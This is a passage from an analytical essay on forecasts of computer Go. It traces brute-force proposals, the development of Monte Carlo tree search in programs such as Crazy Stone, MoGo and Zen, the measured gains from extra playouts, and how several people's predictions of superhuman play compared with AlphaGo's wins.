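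Eric Boesch gave a reason why null-move pruning might also prune little in Go. A null-move cut is possible only when one player has fallen about a full move behind. Early in a Go game, many moves are nearly as good as the best one. If an average move is worth more than two-thirds of the best, a player has to make at least three such moves to lose the value of one turn, and by then the search is six plies deep. Cuts near the bottom of the tree save little because there isn't much left to cut. Boesch thought this condition held for roughly the first 20 moves of a game, so his argument is weaker after that.

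Programmers disagreed about whether null-move pruning had failed in Go. In Muller's thread *Null move in PV*, on a chess programming forum, Rémi Coulom repeated that it had saved time without adding strength. Daniel Shawul replied that it had gained his program two plies or more on the 9×9 board, though a Monte Carlo version later overtook that program. A programmer posting as diep insisted that the technique worked far better in Go than in chess and that he had searched ten plies with it in 1999. He gave no game results and had abandoned the program.

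None of these programs ran on anything like Hsu's proposed hardware, so they don't prove that a 12-ply search would have played badly. But they are evidence against assuming that extra depth adds as much strength in Go as in chess. Magog and Viking got their extra depth by taking shortcuts in the search, but Hsu's machine would have got most of its depth that way too.

The closest thing to a test of the whole approach was Suzie, a chess-style Go program by the chess programmer Chrilly Donninger and the Go programmer Peter Woitke. Donninger reported that it won 60% of its games against the free program GNU Go, a lead of about 70 Elo points. On a 9×9 server, GNU Go was nearly 700 points behind the leading Monte Carlo program, MoGo. Boesch therefore estimated that Suzie was about 600 points behind the best programs on the small board, where a full search has the best chance. The Elo formula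 used in chess gives a program that far behind an expected score of 3%.

Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* raised a more basic objection to Hsu's estimate for evaluation. It disputed his remark that a program need only calculate several moves ahead to see whether a stone is alive, arguing that this problem was as difficult as the original one and that tracking which stored results were still valid would itself be complex and slow. Boesch illustrated the difficulty with a lone black stone in the centre of an empty board. The stone can obviously live, but he bet that nobody would prove it within five years, even with a computer. Programs that solve life-and-death problems often found the key move quickly, then got stuck proving that it worked against every defence. He noted that a glance, or a hundred random games played out from the position, might give the right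 answer.

The reliance on caching seems to me the weakest point in the plan, because caching has to remove more than fifty orders of magnitude from the worst case. Hsu's evidence was that fights in Go are usually local, which is not enough because a ladder can run across the whole board.

Hsu planned to test these ideas. According to a news release reproduced by Reliable Plant as *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game*, he was looking for Chinese graduate students to design a preliminary machine, and a full-scale project would follow if it worked. One member of the mailing list doubted that much would come of it without the money IBM had spent. No Go machine from the project seems to have played in public, and Hsu apparently never ran the test he had planned for the caching scheme.

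### A correct date from the wrong method

In a sidebar, Hsu discussed Monte Carlo programs, which Go programmers were excited about. These programs judge a position by finishing the game many times with partly random moves, so they don't need to prove which stones are alive. He acknowledged their recent success on the 9×9 board but had a hunch that they "won't play a significant role" in beating the best humans on the full board. One programmer on the mailing list wrote that Hsu lost credibility with this statement. Another, Steve Uurtamo, agreed with Hsu. Dailey was much closer than Hsu about the method, since he thought Monte Carlo search was the most promising direction. But he was much further off about the date, because he didn't expect a program to beat the top players for "a few decades".

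In *Cracking Go*, prostoalex's Slashdot thread about the article, a reader called asparagus reached Hsu's date by different reasoning. Asparagus argued that Monte Carlo programs already played at dan level on the 9×9 board and needed about 32 times as much computing power, or five doublings, to do as well on 19×19, so it was "not unreasonable" to expect them to challenge the masters within a decade. Both forecasts gave ten years, but AlphaGo's win can't confirm both, because Hsu assumed that Monte Carlo methods would not matter and asparagus relied on them entirely.

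A forecast that something will happen "within ten years" comes true if any method succeeds in that time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that somebody in 2007 gave Hsu's model a 10% chance of being right, and put the chance of a champion program by 2017 at 80% if the model was right and 30% if it was wrong. On learning only that a program had succeeded in time, that person should raise the model's chance from 10% to about 23%, since 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27) is about 0.23. The increase is modest unless success by any other method was very unlikely.

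AlphaGo's victory gives Hsu's forecast little support. It didn't depend on null-move pruning, stored life-and-death results or a machine that searched 10^14 positions a second, so it didn't test any of them. A brute-force machine might still have worked if somebody had built one. Hsu deserves some credit for the date. Tian (2016) recalled in *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* that many people had expected programs to need another 10 to 30 years to catch up with professionals. Hsu took seriously the possibility that Go would follow chess when most specialists did not. But his arithmetic adds little to that general optimism, since modest changes to it move the date by decades.

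### Simon's chess forecast of 1957

Hsu began his article with an older forecast that proved much too optimistic. On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He had written the address with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They also expected that within the same ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music of real aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Deep Blue beat Kasparov forty years after the address.

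Simon reasoned from a few early programs and the speed of research progress, rather than from hardware. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of his argument. He, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written a program that proved theorems using heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing what to try next. Another program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. One computer played a fair game of checkers, and several had "the rudiments of chess". Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples. He had no estimate of how much search or chess knowledge a champion would need, so he couldn't say how far these programs had to go.

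In Hsu's account of chess history, selective search of the kind Simon favoured "never really made progress", and speed won in the end. By that account, Simon was wrong about both the date and the method. But when the philosopher William Rapaport asked him in 1998 for the source of the chess prediction, Simon replied that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998). That assessment is generous, since the chess forecast was off by thirty years. His case for the method was stronger, because Hsu's team had to add a lot of chess knowledge before Deep Blue could win.

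In their 1997 article, Simon and Munakata also looked beyond chess and expected pattern recognition, and the knowledge it calls up, to gradually replace speed and brute-force search as the main tool for building strong systems. Programmers could not supply all those patterns by hand, so Simon and Munakata urged researchers to build programs that learned from published games and from the programs' own analyses. AlphaGo's networks learned from human games and then from games against themselves. Although Simon's forecast for chess was off by three decades, his view of what a program needed was a much better guide to Go than Hsu's.

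## Monte Carlo tree search, 2006 to 2012

When Hsu played down Monte Carlo programs in 2007, they had been winning tournaments for only about a year, but the idea behind them was fourteen years old. In *Monte Carlo Go* (1993), Bernd Brügmann, a physicist at a Max Planck institute in Munich, proposed choosing a move by finishing the game at random many times and seeing which moves did best on average. He borrowed the approach from simulated annealing, which searches for good solutions to very large problems by making random changes and gradually accepting fewer of the bad ones. A finished game of Go is easy to score by counting, so his program, Gobble, needed no evaluation function for unfinished positions.

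Gobble's only built-in Go knowledge was the rules and a ban on filling in its own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. On a 9×9 board it played at about 25 kyu, somewhat better than a human beginner. Brügmann estimated that a program playing random moves would rank worse than 50 kyu. After 10,000 random games from the empty board, Gobble valued points near the centre at about 5 and the corners at between 1 and 2, so it had arrived at one of the game's rules of thumb that nobody had programmed in. It needed a handicap of two or three stones to have a chance against The Many Faces of Go, a much stronger program.

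The error in an average of random games shrinks only with the square root of the number of games. If single results vary by about 100 points, a program needs around 10,000 games to estimate a move's value to within one point. Brügmann's PC took about a minute to play a few hundred. According to Coulom's *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go*, other programmers did not take Gobble seriously, and the next to work on the idea were three researchers in Paris around 2000.

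### From random games to a search tree

Rémi Coulom, a computer scientist in Lille, added a search tree to the random-game method. Earlier programs either gave every move the same number of random games or permanently discarded moves that did badly at first. Discarding moves is risky because a move can do badly in random games and still have a strong follow-up that a deeper search would find. Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, stored the results of its random games in a tree and gave more games to moves that were doing well, but it never reduced any move's chance of being tried to zero.

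He also had to decide how to combine the results from different replies. The average of all the games through a position is too pessimistic, because it includes games spent on bad moves. The maximum, which is the value of the best-looking move, is too optimistic, because with many moves and few games the best-looking one is probably the luckiest. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Coulom measured both errors on 1,500 positions by comparing each estimate with the result of a search twice as long. After 128 games, the average was about 3 points too low and the maximum 37 points too high. After 262,144 games, both were within 0.6 points. Crazy Stone used a mixture that moved from the average towards the maximum as games accumulated.

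Coulom's program won a six-round online tournament in 2006, which he attributed largely to luck, and then won the 9×9 event at that year's Computer Olympiad. It still won only about a third of its games against GNU Go, which relied on hand-written Go knowledge. Coulom did not expect the method to carry over directly to the full 19×19 board, where he wrote that a global tree search "does not seem reasonable".

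### One simulation, step by step

Programs that use Monte Carlo tree search repeat four steps until their time runs out. Suppose it is Black's turn and Black has won 6 of the 10 simulations that began with move A.

1. Selection: the program follows the tree from the current position, choosing a move at each level on the strength of the results so far. Here it chooses A for Black and then the reply X for White, after which Black has won 1 simulation out of 3.
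2. Expansion: it adds one new position to the tree, the one after Black answers X with Y.
3. Playout: it plays fast, partly random moves for both sides until the game ends, then counts the score. Suppose Black wins.
4. Backup: it adds the win to every position along the path. Y now has 1 win out of 1, X has 2 out of 4 and A has 7 out of 11. It discards the moves of the playout itself.

The program then has to choose a move to play. Choosing the one with the highest win rate is risky, as Alberta researchers Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto explained in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* A move that won 7 of 10 playouts has a higher win rate than one that won 65,000 of 100,000, but 10 playouts are too few to trust. Programs usually play the move with the most wins instead.

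The randomness has a purpose besides speed. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) considers a player who follows fixed rules and finds the best move in 90% of positions. From a given position, that player always produces the same game with the same mistakes, so repeating the game adds no information. Random choices vary the mistakes from game to game, and the average result also shows how easy the position is to win for players who make mistakes.

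### The UCT rule

Selection involves a conflict between using the moves that look best and testing the ones that the program has hardly tried. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, treated this as a gambling problem. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to lose as little as possible while finding the best one. A good strategy is to give each machine the benefit of the doubt, by adding a bonus to its average payout that is larger the less often the gambler has played it. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, applied this strategy at every position in the tree in 2006. They named the result UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees. The program selects the move with the highest value of

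mean result + c·√(ln N / n),

where N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that continued with the move in question, and c sets the size of the bonus. At White's turns the program uses White's results.

Take a position with 100 visits and three moves, and let c be 1. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6.

| Move | Times tried | Win rate | Bonus | Total |
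|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Q | 30 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| R | 10 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program tries R next, although R has the worst record. If R then loses four playouts in a row, its total drops to 0.86 and Q gets a turn. With c at 0.1, the program would have stayed with P instead of trying R. Every move eventually gets another chance because ln N keeps growing, but ln N grows slowly. It only doubles when N goes from 100 visits to 10,000.

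Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's chance of choosing a wrong move falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. They also tested UCT on artificial game trees, one set with two moves per position and 20 plies, another with eight moves and 8 plies. For a tree with b moves per position and d plies, UCT needed on the order of b^(d/2) simulations to choose the right move reliably, which is about what alpha-beta needs. UCT could use fewer simulations if they tolerated a small error rate.

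UCT doesn't shrink the tree a program must search to be certain of the best move. But a program can beat people without that certainty, and it can stop a Monte Carlo search at any moment and still have a reasonable move to play.

### What the method did to the argument from size

Forecasts based on brute force assumed that a program had to search every line of play to some useful depth. Each simulation adds about one position to a Monte Carlo tree, so 256,000 simulations produce a tree of roughly 256,000 positions. With 250 moves per turn, a full search to three plies has 15.6 million positions at the bottom level alone. But if the simulations concentrate on two moves per turn, 256,000 positions are enough for about 17 plies. Doubling the number of legal moves adds little work if early simulations show that the extra moves are bad.

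The selective chess programs that Hsu dismissed had to identify sensible moves before searching them. A Monte Carlo program identifies them during the search and can revise its selection, because a rarely tried move keeps an exploration bonus that can lead the program to try it again.

The other assumption was that somebody would have to write an evaluation function for Go. Hsu's worst-case figure of 10^60 positions came from proving which groups were alive. A playout replaces the proof with a few hundred quick moves, after which the group has either survived or not. Coulom wrote in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* that measuring a win rate to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 playouts. At 300 moves each, that is 3 million moves, which is a lot for a single position but tiny beside 10^60. The tree also reuses this work, because every playout counts towards all the positions above it.

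Programmers still used some Go knowledge. The Alberta researchers called their program Fuego a "know-nothing machine", which describes the basic method better than it describes the strongest programs. Crazy Stone eventually used about 30,000 small patterns of stones, which Coulom generated automatically, to guide its playouts and cut branches from the tree. Its rival MoGo chose its playout moves from a short list based on expert patterns, and used a database of expert games to give new moves a starting value. All of this was knowledge about which moves are plausible, which programmers found much easier to write down or extract from game records than a formula for who is winning.

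### MoGo, Fuego and Zen

MoGo, developed by a group at Université Paris-Sud, beat programs of the older kind on the full board in 2007, a year after Coulom had doubted that a global tree search would work there. Gelly and Silver report in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go* that two additions made MoGo the first program to reach dan level on 9×9. One used prior knowledge to give new positions a starting value. The other, rapid action value estimation (RAVE), let the program learn about many moves from a single playout.

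RAVE relies on the fact that a good point in Go often stays good whatever happens elsewhere on the board. The program therefore scores a move using every playout in which the player made it at any stage, not only those that began with it. In an example from Gelly and colleagues, Black has tried a move immediately only once, and lost. But Black played it at some point in nine playouts and won seven of them, which suggests the move is far more promising than the single loss does. The program combines the two win rates and gives more weight to the direct one as direct trials accumulate. Brügmann's Gobble had scored moves in much the same way in 1993.

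With RAVE, MoGo played best with c set to zero, which removes the exploration bonus from the UCT rule. Its developers thought this was because the playouts kept updating the values of moves that the program hadn't selected, so it did not need to use simulations to test them. They also found that using a stronger player for the playouts could make the whole program weaker. A player that chooses better but more predictable moves repeats its remaining mistakes in every playout, and it is usually slower too.

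On the 9×9 board, MoGo beat the professional Guo Juan in a fast game in 2007 and Catalin Taranu in a slower one in 2008. On 22 August 2009, the open-source program Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, a 9-dan professional and one of the world's top players, in an even 9×9 game. *Fuego* (Enzenberger and Müller, 2009) describes the program as competitive with the best on 9×9 but only "respectable" on 19×19. The strongest program on 19×19 was Zen, which had reached 4 dan on the KGS server by 2012, compared with 6 kyu for the best programs of the older type. In March 2012, Zen beat the 9-dan professional Takemiya Masaki with handicaps of five and then four stones.

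### What a doubling of playouts was worth

If more playouts reliably made these programs stronger, faster hardware might be enough for them to surpass the best humans. Don Dailey, who in 2007 had expected that to take a few decades, ran a large test on the 9×9 board in 2008. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the design. Dailey used MoGo, then one of the best programs, and FatMan, a much weaker one. To make them about equal at the lowest level, he gave MoGo 64 playouts per move and FatMan 1,024. Each further level doubled both numbers. Both programs gained about 100 Elo points per doubling, and the gains shrank as the number of playouts rose. The study stopped at 524,288 playouts, thirteen doublings from 64.

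At the starting levels, FatMan needed sixteen times as many playouts as MoGo to play equally well, so the difference between two programs of the same general type was equivalent to four doublings of playouts.

Petr Baudiš and Jean-loup Gailly did a similar experiment with Pachi, which they present in *PACHI* as one of the strongest open-source programs of 2011. They varied the number of playouts per move and rated Pachi automatically from games against another program. By Grace's reading, a sixfold increase in playouts in the middle of the range added around 260 points. Sixfold is about 2.6 doublings, so each doubling again added about 100 points, and the gain again declined at higher numbers of playouts.

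The decline is clearest in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2010). Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop MoGo, matched MoGo against a copy of itself running half as many simulations. The table adds the rating difference each result implies under the chess formula.

| Simulations of the weaker copy | 9×9 wins for the stronger copy | Elo gain | 19×19 wins for the stronger copy | Elo gain |
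|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

The bottom row is the most relevant for forecasting, because programs in real games ran more simulations than was practical in most published experiments. "100 points per doubling" is therefore an average over a curve that was flattening at the simulation counts the strongest programs used.

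In the forum thread *Go questions*, Coulom estimated that the top programs then needed about five handicap stones against professionals, which he equated to more than 1,000 Elo points. If each doubling took eighteen months and added 100 points, closing a 1,000-point gap would take fifteen years. But on the full board, the gain in the table fell by about 30% per doubling between 16,000 and 256,000 simulations. If it had kept falling at that rate, all later doublings together would have added only about 140 points, and hardware alone would never have closed the gap. This calculation is rough because it depends on two measurements, but it shows how much a forecast depended on whether the gain per doubling stayed constant.

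Games between copies of one program probably also exaggerate the benefit, because a slightly better version can exploit the mistakes that the other still makes. Bourki and colleagues cite a program by Hideki Kato that stopped improving against GNU Go no matter how many simulations it ran. Crazy Stone's early results against GNU Go also suggest diminishing returns. Doubling its time from 4 to 8 minutes per game raised its share of wins from 25% to 32%, and doubling it again raised the share to 36%. These gains are about 60 and 30 Elo points, but the margin of error is wide because each setting was tested in only 100 games. Coulom guessed that returns diminished even faster against humans, but said he had very little data.

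Adding more machines was also less effective than using a faster one. In May 2008 MoGo played at between 1 kyu and 1 dan on a cluster of 64 quad-core computers. *Parallel algorithms* (Wegner, 2008) quotes Olivier Teytaud, one of MoGo's developers, as hoping that huge clusters could do much better. But the search uses the results of earlier simulations to choose where to send each new one, and simulations that run at the same time can't use each other's results. In the 2010 tests, reported in a paper Teytaud co-wrote, 32 machines beat 16 in 63% of games on the full board but in only 52% on 9×9.

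### Fights that random play misjudges

Playouts measure how often players who move partly at random win from a given position. More playouts reduce the noise in that measurement, as Brügmann's square-root rule describes, but they do not reduce the difference between how such players would fare and how good players would.

A group may be safe as long as its owner correctly answers ten threats in a row, each with only one right answer. A human sees that the answers are forced and counts the group as alive. If the playouts find each answer half the time, the group survives in about 1 playout in 1,000, and the program treats it as dead. Running a million playouts would only estimate that wrong value more precisely. The search tree can correct the mistake by storing the right answers one by one, but the sequence scores badly until most of them are stored, so the program spends few simulations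 on it. The convergence proof for UCT guarantees that the search will eventually correct the mistake, but not that it will do so during a game.

Coulom found that most of Crazy Stone's losses to GNU Go came from ladders, long capturing races and deep slides along the edge, all of which GNU Go handled easily. Crazy Stone won by evaluating the whole board better. Its strengths and weaknesses were nearly the reverse of what people expected of a computer.

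A capturing race, or semeai in Japanese, arises when two groups surround each other and neither can live without capturing the other. The outcome depends mostly on the number of liberties on each side and whose turn it is, so even beginners can work out simple cases by counting. Bourki and colleagues set up two such positions and ran more than 1,000 trials in most of their tests. In one position, Black had to play in the race at once, and MoGo with 1,000 simulations did so only 32% of the time. In the other, Black was two liberties ahead and had already won the race, so the right move was elsewhere. MoGo played elsewhere every time with 1,000 simulations, but only 58% of the time with 30,000, wasting its turn in the rest.

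They then added a solver to MoGo that worked out races exactly. When MoGo gave a bonus to the moves the solver identified as necessary, its success rate in the first position rose to 79%, but in the second it still wasted its turn about half the time with 30,000 simulations. Another version discarded every playout in which the race ended differently from the solver's result, and with 30,000 simulations it never found a good move in the second position. A playout could match the solver's result and still include two unnecessary black moves, so the program misjudged how the race would affect the rest of the board. None of the versions won more than half its games against plain MoGo.

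RAVE could also make a program miss a good move. Müller posted a position to the computer Go mailing list in which White's only good move worked if played immediately but lost if played later. In nearly all the playouts that contained the move, White played it too late, so Fuego gave it a very low value and did not find it. But switching RAVE off did not fix the errors in capturing races, so the main fault was in the playouts.

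### Doubts about a ceiling

The German mathematician Ingo Althöfer recalled that several Monte Carlo programmers had told him in 2010 and 2011 that the method would soon reach its limit, and that he had believed them. Zen's wins against Takemiya changed his mind. In *Provocative Question*, a forum thread from March 2012, he wrote that he no longer knew what to expect and that "the heavens for computer go seem to be open."

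The Go players who replied were more sceptical. One player could not see how the method could ever reach the level of top professionals. Another, gowan, wrote that for solid professional strength "a new approach will be necessary", because nobody had yet developed a good function for evaluating positions. A third answered that programs didn't need to understand Go as people do and only had to pick the best moves.

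The Alberta researchers admitted in 2014 that progress had slowed in the past few years, but they still expected programs to match the best humans eventually. Schaeffer, who ten years earlier hadn't expected to live to see this, now thought it plausible that it would happen soon. The ratings on CGOS, a server where Go programs play one another, also show the slowdown. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the highest rating over time and describes slow progress from 2006 to 2012, then a big jump on the full board when deep learning arrived in 2016. The server was closed between 2012 and 2015, so the graph can't show whether Monte Carlo programs had stopped improving by then.

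Gowan's post came closest to what happened. AlphaGo kept the tree search but added neural networks trained to judge positions and suggest moves. Once networks had replaced the playouts entirely, doubling the search was again worth about 200 Elo points, even for a very strong program, according to *ELF OpenGo* (2019). This suggests that the programmers were right about a ceiling on playouts but wrong about one on tree search.

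## Forecasts drawn from the programs' rising ranks

Some forecasters extrapolated from the programs' strength and rate of improvement to estimate when they would match the best humans, ignoring both the size of Go and the way the programs played it. This method requires a record of results and a common scale for amateurs and professionals. Between 2011 and 2015, four people working from similar records predicted dates ranging from 2015 to 2024.

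### The Ing prizes and Zen's climb

The longest record comes from handicap games. From 1985 to 2000 the Ing Foundation of Taiwan sponsored a yearly tournament for Go programs, and in most years from 1989 the winner went on to play strong young humans, usually inseis (trainee professionals) of about amateur 6 dan. The website computer-go.info lists the results. A program that won two games out of three earned a prize, and the next prize required winning with fewer handicap stones.

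| Handicap | Prize in Taiwanese dollars | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 17 stones | 100,000 | Goliath, 1991 |
| 15 stones | 150,000 | HandTalk, 1995 |
| 13 stones | 200,000 | HandTalk, 1995 |
| 11 stones | 250,000 | HandTalk, 1997 |
| 9 stones | 400,000 | Nobody |
| None, best of seven games | 40,000,000 | Nobody |

The top prize was worth about US$1.3 million at the 2000 exchange rate, but no program came close to winning it. Between 1998 and 2000, programs lost all nine of their games with a nine-stone handicap.

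The prizes the programs won may overstate their strength, because the young players had little practice against computers. HandTalk's 1997 result implies a strength of about 6 kyu. But in 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, then an amateur 5 kyu, beat it after giving it a handicap of at least 17 stones, which implies a strength closer to 21 kyu. He had learned its weaknesses over many games, and his commercial copy may have been weaker than the tournament version.

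Monte Carlo programs were harder to exploit in this way, since their play is partly random and a trap that works once may not work again. They also improved much faster. In August 2008 MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat the 8-dan professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap. In March 2012 Zen, running on four ordinary PCs, beat Takemiya with a handicap of only four stones.

Zen's rank on the KGS server rose just as quickly, from 1 dan in 2009 to 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012 (Ball, 2012, *Computers are very good at the game of Go*). Ball counted only 105 players ranked 6 dan or above among those who had played rated American tournament games in 2011. He thought the same version of Zen might become world champion with a few more orders of magnitude of computing time. That forecast assumes the gain from each doubling of computing time would not keep shrinking.

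Zen did better in fast games. A Go player who posted as yoyoma reported in June 2011 that a version on six linked computers had reached 5 dan with about 15 seconds per move, and that such programs typically lost about one rank at slower speeds (yoyoma, in *Computers reach 5d on KGS*). A forecaster's starting figure could therefore differ by about one rank depending on whether he looked at fast games or slow ones, and championship games are slow.

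### The bet between Darren Cook and John Tromp

In 1997, the year of Hut's hundred-year forecast, Darren Cook asked computer Go enthusiasts when programs would reach 1 dan and when they would beat the world champion. John Tromp, a player of about 1 dan, found the guesses optimistic and wondered whether people would bet money on them. According to Ball, he offered to bet that he "won't be beaten in a 10 game match before the year 2011". Cook took the bet for $1,000.

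They settled the bet just before the deadline, on 28 and 29 December 2010, in a match shortened to seven games. Tromp, by then listed as 2 dan, beat The Many Faces of Go 4–0. Some players had expected this. One wrote on a Go forum that August that Tromp would win the bet, although an unfamiliar program might surprise him in the first game or two (*Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* (2010)).

Tromp played a rerun on KGS in January 2012, this time against Zen on a single computer with twelve processor cores. Each side had 90 minutes plus overtime. Zen won 3–1.

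Tromp won his bet, but by a narrow margin for a forecast made thirteen years ahead. The margin may have been even narrower than the year or so between the matches, because Zen already held 3 dan on KGS in 2010 and Tromp played a different program that December. Cook's prediction was still much closer to the truth than most forecasts about world champions. It was easier to make, because it concerned a level only about ten ranks above the programs of the 1990s and the two men had agreed on exactly what would count.

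### No progress against professionals for three years

Zen reached 6 dan in fast games in March 2012. In *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, yoyoma (2012) polled forum members on how long a program would take to hold 7 dan. Of the 27 who voted, 22 said less than two years, two said two to three years, two said more than five, and one said they would quit Go before it happened. Nobody chose three to five years, the correct range. Zen reached 7 dan on 28 January 2016, a day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo, reportedly with the help of neural networks its programmers had recently added.

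Handicap games show the same stall. Crazy Stone beat two 9-dan players with four stones, Ishida Yoshio in 2013 and Yoda Norimoto in 2014, but Zen lost to Yoda at that handicap. In March 2015 Cho Chikun, also 9 dan, lost to DolBaram at four stones and beat Crazy Stone at three. That November, Lian Xiao, a 7-dan, beat DolBaram at four and five stones, then lost at six. Three and a half years after Takemiya's defeat, the publicly known programs still needed about four stones.

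### Four forecasts from one record

Extending a measured trend is often a sensible way to forecast. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) scored a year of his own predictions about AI and found they did only slightly better than chance overall. They were most accurate where he knew the area well and could extrapolate from numbers, and less accurate where he had relied on a few optimistic experts.

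In February 2016, Brundage looked back at forecasts for Go. He reported that Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the program Aya, had extrapolated the trend in program strength as of 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, used the same kind of evidence and got a much later date. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he put Zen at 6 dan in fast games as of 2012 and the recent rate of improvement at about one dan a year. If that continued, he wrote, programs might beat the world champion "in about a decade". The decade could start from the 2012 figure or from the book's publication, which puts the forecast between 2022 and 2024.

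When Crazy Stone beat Yoda in March 2014, Alan Levinovitz asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom said maybe ten years, but added that he did not like to make predictions. Levinovitz thought even this might be too optimistic, since the lack of progress over the previous year could mean that programs had run into a barrier between amateurs and professionals. The American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"* (2014) discusses the article Levinovitz wrote for Wired that May.

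Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, was more optimistic than Coulom. At the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in January 2015, Brundage asked him how long it would take to build a superhuman Go program, and Bowling said five years at most.

The size of each forecast's error depends on which win counts as the predicted event. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, but he was not then the top-ranked player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates top human-level play to 2017, because AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Ke Jie in May of that year.

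| Forecaster | Made | Method | Predicted date | Error against March 2016 | Error against May 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamashita | 2011 | Trend in program strength | 2015 | About 1 year early | About 2 years early |
| Bostrom | 2014, with 2012 data | One dan a year | 2022 to 2024 | 6 to 8 years late | 5 to 7 years late |
| Coulom | March 2014 | Expert judgement | 2024 | 8 years late | 7 years late |
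| Bowling | January 2015 | Expert judgement | By January 2020 | Correct, nearly 4 years to spare | Correct, over 2 years to spare |

Bowling's answer was an upper limit, which is easier to get right than a date. He also had the latest information of the four, since programmers had begun trying deep neural networks in Go in late 2014.

### How many ranks were left

Yamashita and Bostrom both extrapolated from the programs' rising ranks, but the dates they forecast are at least seven years apart. Most of that gap could come from differences in how they converted amateur ranks into professional ones.

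computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats a 1-dan professional as equal to an amateur of 6⅓ dan and each further professional rank as a third of a stone. A 9-dan professional then comes out at amateur 9 dan. On that scale Zen, at 6 dan, was three stones short of the top, and at one stone a year it would have got there in 2015. Starting from its slow-game strength adds a year and gives 2016.

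At one dan a year, a program would gain ten ranks in a decade. Bostrom may have reached that number by counting one more amateur rank, from 6 to 7 dan, and then nine professional ranks as if each were as wide as an amateur one. However he counted, the handicap results suggest that the gap was smaller. Zen beat Takemiya with a four-stone handicap in the same month that it reached 6 dan. If ten full ranks had separated them, it should have needed about ten stones. Takemiya was 61 and past his best, but that hardly explains a difference of six stones.

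The website's scale is an approximation too. It assumes that a stone represents the same difference in strength at every level, and it mixes rating systems that differ considerably. Some evidence suggested that the last few stones would be harder to gain. Michael Harré, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sydney, found that players' moves became more predictable as they improved, up to near-professional strength, and then less predictable. His best guess was that professionals let the rest of the board influence their local moves in some new way. That would be a problem for programs that learned local patterns, though Harré's finding doesn't show how many years it would take to solve.

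### Which years to extend

The website's scale also shows how much the choice of years matters. It values a handicap of n stones at n − ½. Zen beat Takemiya, a 9 dan, with a four-stone handicap, which puts Zen at 9 − 3.5 = 5.5 dan. Kim, an 8-dan professional, counts as 8⅔ and gave MoGo nine stones, which puts MoGo at 8⅔ − 8.5, or about 0.2, just under 1 dan. Programs gained 5.3 stones between August 2008 and March 2012, or about 1.5 a year. At that rate they would have made up the remaining 3.5 stones in 2.4 years.

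The next table repeats the calculation for other periods, using Goliath's win in 1991, HandTalk's in 1997 and DolBaram's against Cho in 2015.

| Period extended | Stones gained per year | Date of parity with a 9-dan professional |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 to 1997 | 1.2 | 2009 |
| 1997 to 2008 | 0.4 | 2028 |
| 2008 to 2012 | 1.5 | 2014 |
| 2012 to 2015 | 0 | Never |
| 1991 to 2012 | 0.8 | 2016 |

The longest period gives the right year, which supports using as much of the record as possible. But that forecast extends a line through only two points, each based on three games or fewer. If Zen was one stone weaker than the Takemiya game suggests, the date moves to late 2017, and if it was one stone stronger, to early 2015. MoGo also used 3,200 processor cores against Kim, while Zen used 22 against Takemiya, so the rise in rank reflects only part of the improvement in software.

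Coulom's and Bowling's forecasts were both consistent with past rates of progress. Coulom's ten years meant closing a gap of 3.5 stones at 0.35 stones a year, close to the rate before Monte Carlo programs became successful. That was a reasonable guess in March 2014, since programs had made no progress against professionals for two years. Bowling's limit of five years required at least 0.7 stones a year, a little less than the average since 1991.

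Yamashita had the opposite luck. His date was good, even though the steady progress it assumed did not happen. He made the forecast while programs were still rising quickly in rank, and the rise stopped about a year later. If he had redone the calculation in early 2015 with the latest results, he would have predicted a later, less accurate date.

### Allowing for new money

For most of the history of computer Go, individuals and very small teams wrote the programs, and the trend in ranks reflected what they could do with the computers they had. A large company could change that trend by assigning more people and machines to the problem. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. The developer Alex Champandard recalled that game-AI specialists at a gathering around the start of 2015 generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone similar could speed up progress in Go.

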